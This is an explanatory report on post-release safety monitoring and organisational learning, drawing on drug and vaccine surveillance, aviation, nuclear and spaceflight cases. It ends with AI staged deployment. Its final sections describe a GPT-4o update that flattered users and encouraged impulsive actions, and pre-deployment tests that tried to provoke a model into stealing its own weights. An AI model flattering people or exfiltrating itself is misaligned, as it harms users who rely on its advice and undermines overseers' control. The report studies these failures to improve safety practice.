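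The reporting rate also varies widely, and investigators seldom know it in advance. The CDC later estimated that about half of the intussusception cases after RotaShield had been reported, which is a high rate by these standards. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. Only 4% had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

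### RotaShield

The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). In the previous eight years it had received four such reports for all other vaccines combined. Most of the infants had become ill after their first dose and within a week of a dose, which would be odd if the timing were random.

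The agency then turned to active surveillance. Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider in northern California, had given the vaccine to 9,802 infants and was already monitoring them because the FDA had required a follow-up study as a condition of the licence. Its records showed nine cases of intussusception, three of them in vaccinated infants. After adjustment for age, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants. This estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 50) because only one of the three had become ill within a week of a dose. Data from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate, but the numbers were again too small to be conclusive.

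The reports to VAERS were just as ambiguous. By chance alone, 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception in the week after a dose, and VAERS had reports of only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June. That would have been reassuring if doctors had reported every case, but if they had reported only half, the true number was about 22, which is above the number expected by chance.

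On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination. It noted that the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting for better evidence would do little harm. That evidence came from a study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to have the condition three to seven days after their first dose. When the CDC made its recommendation, it knew of only about 15 of the 98 cases reported to VAERS that investigators had confirmed by the end of the year.

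It took nine months from licensing to collect ten reports, but only another six weeks to interpret them and suspend the vaccine. However, people were already looking for this problem. The label named intussusception and asked doctors to report it, and the CDC checked the reports early because of the cases in the trials. Intussusception was also fairly easy to detect, since it is distinctive, followed soon after vaccination, and affected about one infant in 10,000. By comparison, the oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses.

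### The Johnson & Johnson pause

In 2021 American officials responded to a much rarer problem less than seven weeks after the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February. On 13 April, Schuchat and Marks (2021) announced in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that the agencies were reviewing six cases of a rare blood clot after more than 6.8 million doses had been given. The clots were in veins that drain the brain, and the patients had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine that day and lifted the pause on 23 April.

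At that rate, a trial would have needed about 3.4 million participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. No company could run a trial that large before release, so the risk was in practice unforeseeable when the first trials were designed.

By April, however, doctors had a reason to look for it. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* that European doctors had described similar clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, mostly in women under 60. Both vaccines used a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells. Unlike an ordinary clot, a clot with low platelets is also unusual enough to stand out.

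Officials detected the problem and acted on it quickly, but they took longer to decide how the Janssen vaccine should be used. In April the CDC's advisers supported resuming its use with a warning, as MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) report in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. In December the advisers recommended the other available vaccines over it, according to Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. A pause can give officials time to warn doctors and gather data even if it's too short to settle the balance of risks.

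### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, reached the American market in 1999. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. About 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, versus 0.1% of those on naproxen.

Merck explained the result by saying that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no group taking neither drug, so it couldn't show whether one drug was harmful or the other was protective. From 2002 the label included information about the heart risk, but the drug stayed on sale. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo.

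In this case, it took about a year to detect the problem and four years to interpret it. The evidence was uncertain, but Merck also had a strong financial reason to prefer the reassuring explanation. A placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk could have settled the question sooner, but the answer came from a trial with a different purpose.

More reports from doctors would probably not have helped much, because heart attacks are common among older people and a doctor whose patient had one would have little reason to blame a painkiller. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) uses heart attacks as its example of a harm that searching health records might detect better than waiting for reports.

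According to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, the withdrawal caused a public outcry largely because the drug had stayed on sale for years despite talk of its side effects. Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which ordered the agency to build a national system for active surveillance.

### Searching records without a suspect

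The FDA's system, Sentinel, held data on 128.7 million currently insured people in April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). Insurers and other partners keep their own records in a shared format. To study a drug, the centre sends them all the same program, and each runs it and returns only summary results.

Sentinel has been useful for measuring risks that somebody already suspected. After a published report described an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took such drugs and how often they had the same problem. It then approved new label warnings.

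There is much less evidence that monitoring finds problems nobody suspected. After pilots in 2022, the FDA began routinely searching the records of people taking widely used new drugs for any unexpected excess of harm. Two of these searches produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial review.

A British pilot described by Norén and colleagues had similar results. Reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals from family doctors' records, closed more than 400 at the first check, and found no new side effects in the few they investigated fully. Norén and colleagues also cite a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data, and most of those involved checking a problem that had first appeared in a trial or in doctors' reports.

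False alarms make unexpected problems harder to find. If an analyst uses insurance records to compare a drug's users with other patients on 2,000 diagnoses, and each comparison has a 1% chance of triggering a false alert, there will be about 20 false alerts. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but also hide some real problems. Insurance records also leave out many clinical details. An AI developer that logs everything its agents do has fuller records than an insurer, but still has to decide which of thousands of odd patterns to investigate.

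These results don't prove that untargeted searches are useless. The FDA has mostly searched for problems with popular new drugs, which may have had few problems left to find. The review also covers many years in which hardly anyone could search records on this scale. Norén and colleagues want wider use of such data and blame slow access and incompatible formats for some of the poor results. For now, most new side effects are still discovered because a person found a case strange enough to report.

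### What changed after the 2007 law

The law that created Sentinel also let the FDA require companies to do safety studies after approval. It set deadlines for negotiating label changes and let the agency order a change if the company refused. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, examined whether safety problems then led to action sooner. They studied all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and followed them until the end of 2024, for a median of 12.1 years. Drugs approved before 25 March 2008 formed the "before" group.

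They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications, as Downing did for an earlier cohort. The FDA took at least one of these actions for 130 drugs (23.2%). AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 14.5% of the drugs gained a boxed warning, 13.8% had a safety communication, and 1.4% left the market for safety reasons.

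| | Approved before the law took effect | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with an action within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to first action, for those drugs only | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The main result was that, after adjustment for differences between the drugs, the estimated time to the first action was 40% as long after the law as before it (time ratio 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.07). The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the law had no effect, because the data are compatible with a large improvement as well as with no change.

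The fall in the median from 3.1 to 1.8 years was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret because it includes only drugs with an action in their first five years. The median could have fallen because the FDA acted sooner on the same problems, or because fewer problems led to action in the fourth and fifth years. At the old rate, about 82 of the later drugs would have had an action within five years, instead of 57. If the missing 25 actions would have been the slowest, their absence alone would lower the median to roughly 2.4 years, so it could explain about half of the drop.

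A before-and-after comparison can show that outcomes changed around the time of a law, but it can't easily show that the law caused the change. Over the same years, the FDA approved more drugs through expedited programmes, and companies developed different kinds of drug. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured. A stronger design would add a group that the law didn't affect, such as the same drugs in a country that kept its old rules. If action became faster there too, something other than the law was probably responsible.

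Doernberg and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not designed to establish cause. They suggest that the FDA's new power to order label changes could explain the earlier actions. If so, the agency became faster at acting on problems, which is little evidence that anyone found them faster.

They also looked for characteristics associated with earlier or later action among 260 drugs approved after October 2013. A time ratio below 1 means action came sooner.

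| Characteristic | Time ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough therapy (a programme for drugs that look much better than existing ones) | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |
| FDA review longer than 400 days | 0.16 | 0.03–0.73 |
| Fast track (a programme for drugs that meet an unmet need) | 0.22 | 0.08–0.64 |
| Small molecule, as opposed to a biologic | 0.24 | 0.07–0.81 |
| Safety study required at approval | 0.35 | 0.15–0.80 |
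| Orphan drug (for a rare disease) | 8.29 | 2.43–28.27 |

The result for orphan drugs is what we would expect when failures are rare. Because so few patients take these drugs, a long period without reported problems is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a widely used drug.

### Required studies after approval

Regulators can also make a company look for problems as a condition of approval. In *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (2019), Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues report that nearly 90% of new drugs in the United States come with at least one required study, but only 31% of the requirements are for clinical trials, patient registries or studies that follow patients forward in time. Of the 110 new drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 37 had no requirement or formal commitment for a new clinical study.

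Skydel and colleagues checked which trials the companies ran on those 37 drugs anyway. They found 600 company trials covering 31 of the drugs, but only 12% of the trials were confined to the use the FDA first approved. Most tested the drug for other diseases, which makes commercial sense because a new use brings new customers. The median trial had 44 participants. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 44 people could still affect almost 7% of patients.

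South Korea used to require a post-marketing study for nearly every new drug. Wolter, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*, reviewed the 24 such studies that Pfizer completed between 2000 and 2024. The studies enrolled 21,179 patients and took 3.8 years on average, and none produced important new safety information. Korea finished abolishing the general requirement in February 2025.

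Wolter and colleagues work for Pfizer, which benefits from lighter requirements, but their result is plausible given how the regulator designed the studies. It usually set a target of either 600 or 3,000 patients regardless of how many people had the disease, and 14 of the 24 studies missed their original target. The studies also had no comparison group. Even a study that reached 3,000 patients could reliably detect only side effects that affect at least one patient in 1,000, and many of those should already have appeared in the trials before approval.

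## Do organisations learn from incidents and near misses?

For years, South Korea required follow-up studies of new drugs, but Pfizer's studies produced almost no new information. Commercial aviation has learned far more from its accidents and near misses, and people who want safer hospitals often cite it as a model.

### Aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) of MIT calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it. That chance fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

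Independent investigators probably deserve some of the credit. In the United States, airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board has been fully independent since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, which makes and enforces the rules. The board cannot order changes, but the FAA must respond to its recommendations. Under international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

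Investigators can only learn about close calls that someone reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that a different body would have to receive the reports. A pilot who reported a mistake to the FAA would have been admitting it to the agency that could suspend their licence. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA has helped to pay for it.

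A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record a violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it excludes pilots whom the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years.

Two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever could fix it, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter. After the analysis, the staff destroy the original report. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. In another case, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

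From 2014 to 2023, ASRS received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. The other reports can still be useful, because researchers search the database for patterns and a monthly newsletter describes common mistakes to pilots.

Reporting cannot explain all of the fall in deaths. Fatal accident rates had already dropped steeply in the 1960s, before ASRS existed, as airlines replaced propeller aircraft with more reliable jets. Later improvements included better simulators, weather radar and collision alarms. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. The alarm and the reporting system arrived at about the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate. Counting reports doesn't solve this problem, because the number depends on how willing people are to report as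 well as on how often things go wrong.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry had a warning similar to the United Airlines one. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio went through the same early stages as the later accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty. As at Three Mile Island, the operators cut off the emergency cooling water. But the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes they realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak.

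A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, saw how dangerous this could have been. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell operators to keep the emergency pumps running until another cooling system had taken over or temperature and pressure had returned to normal. Staff in another department worried that this might overfill the system, and nobody settled the question. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, records that his warning had led to no new instructions when the accident happened 13 months later. James Creswell, a government inspector, had also been pressing his superiors about Davis-Besse. He finally met two members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission six days before the accident.

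The President's Commission attributed much of this to attitudes. After years of operation without a known injury to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on large failures, such as a huge pipe breaking, and assumed that if a plant could survive those, smaller ones needed little study. Yet small failures happen much more often, and operators have to handle many of them by hand.

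In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that a warning from one plant would reach all the others. Its staff review events at every American plant and send out the lessons. Teams that include engineers from other companies also inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. The chief executives see one another's ratings at a private meeting, and a good rating can reduce a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this worked because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry, so the better companies had a strong reason to pressure the worse ones.

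The record after 1979 fits that account. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the early 2000s. But regulators also rewrote their rules after Three Mile Island, and companies bought simulators and redesigned control rooms. All American plants joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

The system also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse itself. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s, and staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years but had come to treat them as a cleaning problem.

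### Learning and forgetting

Spaceflight is a good subject for measuring how much organisations learn, because launches are easy to count and their outcomes are usually clear. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared the effects of earlier successes and failures on an organisation's later launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. The study found little significant learning from success.

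They also estimated how quickly the benefit of experience faded. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. At the same yearly rates, about 56% of the knowledge from a failure and less than 1% of the knowledge from a success would remain after five years. These percentages are statistical estimates of how much past launches still improve later ones, not measurements of what the engineers remembered.

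Survivorship bias may explain part of the result. A launch programme that keeps failing usually loses its funding, so organisations with both early failures and many later launches are likely to be the ones that recovered. Learning is also easier with rockets, because a failed launch is impossible to ignore and produces a lot of flight data.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, found that drug companies learned from serious errors, but that the learning faded. It covered 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). An error counted as serious if the FDA refused to approve a drug, or if a drug gained a new boxed warning or left the market for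 safety reasons. After an error, companies tested their drugs more, published more on new clinical trials and applied for fewer patents. This effect weakened as staff left, new executives arrived, and a long period without trouble made people complacent.

Haunschild and colleagues argue that companies swing between safety and other goals because they cannot give full attention to both, and say that no company in their data did. However, they define errors broadly. As the studies of drug approvals showed, a new boxed warning can reflect a side effect too rare for any trial to find, so some of these companies may not have forgotten any lesson about safety. A company that has just lost a major drug may also apply for fewer patents because it has less money.

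### Why near misses teach so little

A near miss should help people learn about a danger without suffering a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people learn from near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than people who did not.

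Taking more risk after a near miss can be rational. If a part breaks and the aircraft lands safely, its engineers learn that the part can break, but also that the aircraft may be able to land without it. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of learning did not fully explain their results. Participants felt safer after the near misses but had not necessarily lowered their estimates of the probability of failure.

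How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to risk. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions if they thought of it as one that almost happened.

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used records of 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007 to see whether airlines had fewer accidents after different kinds of event. They compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not produce the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not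 after near misses with no clear sign of danger.

ASRS can encourage pilots to report minor mistakes, but their airlines may not change anything in response, which is an important limit on the aviation model. According to Newswise, Madsen noted that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Airlines can't investigate every error, so they tend to choose the frightening ones, which may not be the most likely to cause the next accident.

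### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how engineers become used to warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group gradually comes to accept evidence of a fault that its own standards originally ruled out.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of its booster rockets. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, ran tests, and found that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint. So they judged the damage acceptable and continued flying. When later flights brought worse damage, they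 repeated these steps and accepted that too.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers mostly followed the rules. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before, and they documented it properly. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, compares the process to status quo bias, because people interpret a warning to fit what they already believe.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended waiting. They had no evidence that the rings would be safe below 53°F. A NASA official said he was "appalled", according to VICE, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly later recalled that his side had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas engineers normally had to show that it was safe.

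The evidence linking cold to ring damage was stronger than it looked that evening. The engineers had compared only the launches with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. If they had included the undamaged launches, they would have seen that all four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

Some critics think Vaughan's explanation excuses the managers too much. The presidential commission that investigated Challenger gave more weight to schedule pressure and to the manufacturer's managers, who overruled their own engineers. Both accounts can be true, because years of accepting damaged O-rings would have made it easier for a manager under pressure to dismiss one more warning.

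NASA redesigned the joint but fell into the same habit with a different part. Foam insulation sometimes broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. In October 2002, a piece hit one of the boosters on a flight of the shuttle Atlantis, and NASA investigated very little because the mission succeeded. Three months later, foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Managers decided that it was no threat, despite engineers' concerns, and the damaged shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Sally Ride, who helped investigate both accidents, saw "echoes" of Challenger in the loss of Columbia, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

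Foam had hit the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Managers took these flights as a sign that foam was harmless, but seven flights were too few to show that. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, seven strikes without a loss are compatible with any risk from zero to about one shuttle lost in every three strikes.

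Leadership seems to affect whether people recognise such events as near misses. BYU News describes a study of NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, in which staff were more likely to classify an anomaly as a near miss when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Columbia flew during a period when staff reported few near misses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

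The same aircraft had been through a near miss the day before. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that MCAS was using. They flew on to Jakarta and reported some faulty readings to the maintenance staff, but left out the most important facts, including that they had needed to switch off the motor. The next crew therefore took off without knowing what had happened or how their colleagues had dealt with it.

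On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the controls by hand. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March and the United States on 13 March. The public learned of the FAA estimate that December, when a committee of Congress released the analysis.

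The estimate of fifteen crashes covered about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. If each flew for 30 years, that would be 144,000 aircraft-years, or one crash for every 9,600. Airlines had only a few hundred of the aircraft at the time, and these flew for very roughly 120 aircraft-years between the two crashes. At that rate, the chance of another crash in that period was a little over 1%, which may help to explain why it seemed acceptable to keep flying for a few months while waiting for new software.

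But before the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX had flown for fewer than 200 aircraft-years. One crash in 200 aircraft-years is almost 50 times the rate the FAA's estimate implies. A rate based on a single crash is very uncertain, and the new instructions should have reduced the danger. Still, the FAA needed strong evidence to conclude that Lion Air had been so unlucky. The agency's estimate depended on how reliably pilots would respond, which the first crash had put in doubt.

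As with Merck's Vioxx trial, there was also a possible explanation in which the product was not at fault. Lion Air had fitted a badly calibrated second-hand sensor and then flown the aircraft with unresolved faults, so the crash could be seen as one airline's failure. The airline's errors and Boeing's design both contributed, but only the design was common to every 737 MAX.

### Health care

Hospitals have tried to copy aviation, with less success. In 2000 the British Department of Health published *An Organisation with a Memory*, which proposed a national system for reporting medical errors. One of its examples was the injection of drugs into the spine by mistake, which had killed or paralysed at least 13 patients since 1985. Vincristine, a cancer drug that doctors inject into a vein, is nearly always fatal if it goes into the spine. In January 2001, doctors in Nottingham mistakenly injected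 it into the spine of an 18-year-old patient, Wayne Jowett, who died a month later.

The new system opened in 2003, and by the mid-2010s it was receiving more than a million reports a year, over ten times as many as ASRS. Carl Macrae, who had previously studied airline safety investigators, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the wrong aspects of aviation's approach. Hospitals and regulators tried to collect as many reports as possible and often treated a high number as a success. Airlines used reports mainly to decide what to investigate, and specialists then followed up the important ones with people who could make changes. A hospital learns little from thousands of reports about patients' falls if it doesn't investigate any of them.

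Some warnings did lead to changes. In 2002 an English safety agency told hospitals to remove concentrated potassium chloride from ordinary wards, where staff had mistaken it for harmless solutions, and hospitals widely complied. Any hospital could make this simple change by itself. Preventing spinal injection errors was harder, because the surest remedy was a connector that would not fit an ordinary syringe, and manufacturers around the world had to agree on a design. An international standard for such connectors appeared only in 2016. In 2017 England also set up an independent body, modelled on the one for aviation, to investigate medical accidents.

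### When the remedy is expensive

The successful examples from ASRS mostly involve problems that were cheap to fix. Repainting a taxiway or correcting a chart costs little and embarrasses almost nobody. When a remedy is expensive, aviation's record is much more like NASA's. Airlines put the Comet back into service before anyone had explained the first crash, and the 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash.

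Another example is the collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners came fairly close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had data on these events. Acting on it would have meant moving or restricting a helicopter route that the military and police used, and the FAA took that step only after the crash.

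Whether an organisation acts on a warning also depends on what it would lose by acting. The CDC could recommend postponing RotaShield on incomplete evidence partly because it did not sell the vaccine. Boeing, Merck and the shuttle programme had to judge evidence that threatened their own product or schedule. INPO partly solved this problem by giving competing companies a reason to care about each other's safety.

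Histories of disasters can make these decisions look easier than they were. Investigators search the records after an accident and nearly always find a warning, but they seldom count the similar warnings that came to nothing. By the time Columbia was lost, NASA had listed more than 4,000 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of them. It could not have stopped flying for every waiver. Engineers need a way to decide which warnings justify stopping. The ETOPS guidelines provided one for engine shutdowns by setting an acceptable rate before anyone knew which airline or engine maker would exceed it.

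## What has limited release revealed about AI models that tests had missed?

OpenAI calls its version of staged deployment "iterative deployment". The company releases successive models, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI progress to come in one sudden leap, which developers could practise for only by treating each earlier model with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and that gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

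The argument depends on the next model resembling the current one. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says it might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed, if a model's risks became unacceptable.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Over nine months OpenAI released four versions of increasing size, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals gave researchers time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

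By November, a survey had found that people gave text from the largest version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. The small difference between the top two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which it considered too unreliable to use alone.

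The lack of evidence was not very informative, because OpenAI had published the weights of each version and could neither recall them nor see how people used them. OpenAI also released a more capable model at each stage, so finding few problems with a smaller version was weak evidence about a larger one.

Outsiders can also make a model available before its developer plans to. In MIT Technology Review, Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who recreated OpenAI's GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that in 2022 Stability AI began offering access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

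OpenAI now says its handling of GPT-2 reflected an earlier, more cautious view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He considered the GPT-2 release an early case of iterative deployment. He also objected that the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The next month, OpenAI had to decide how to respond to a warning that fell far short of that standard.

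### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company had run before the release. Staff had tested the model on sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation. Safety tests had mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff had also chatted with the model, and a small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage.

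The question sets and the user trial gave good results. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update reached all users on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had taken about three days to recognise the failure and two more to remove it. In that time the update was available to all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

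OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

The update passed a small first stage, the A/B test, but that test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, just as more pressure cycles on a new, dry fuselage would have reassured Boeing's engineers.

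OpenAI did not foresee the failure in this update, but it could have. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's guidelines for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had people researching related problems, but its release process did not test for it. The company learned from wide use how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was harder to predict. That reliance made flattery more dangerous than it would have been in a tool for writing code.

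OpenAI added sycophancy tests and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. The last change is probably the most useful, because testers can notice problems that nobody has designed a test for. A few days of use could not have revealed slower harms, such as growing emotional dependence.

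### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work, which let defenders use the model's abilities before attackers could. But the company learned more about the model's failures from an earlier stage, when only its staff and a few outside testers had access.

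Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a new precaution the company took before letting staff use an early version of the model widely as an agent. It spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. A small group ran about a dozen assessments. They placed the model in simulated scenarios, tried to provoke it into stealing its own weights, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

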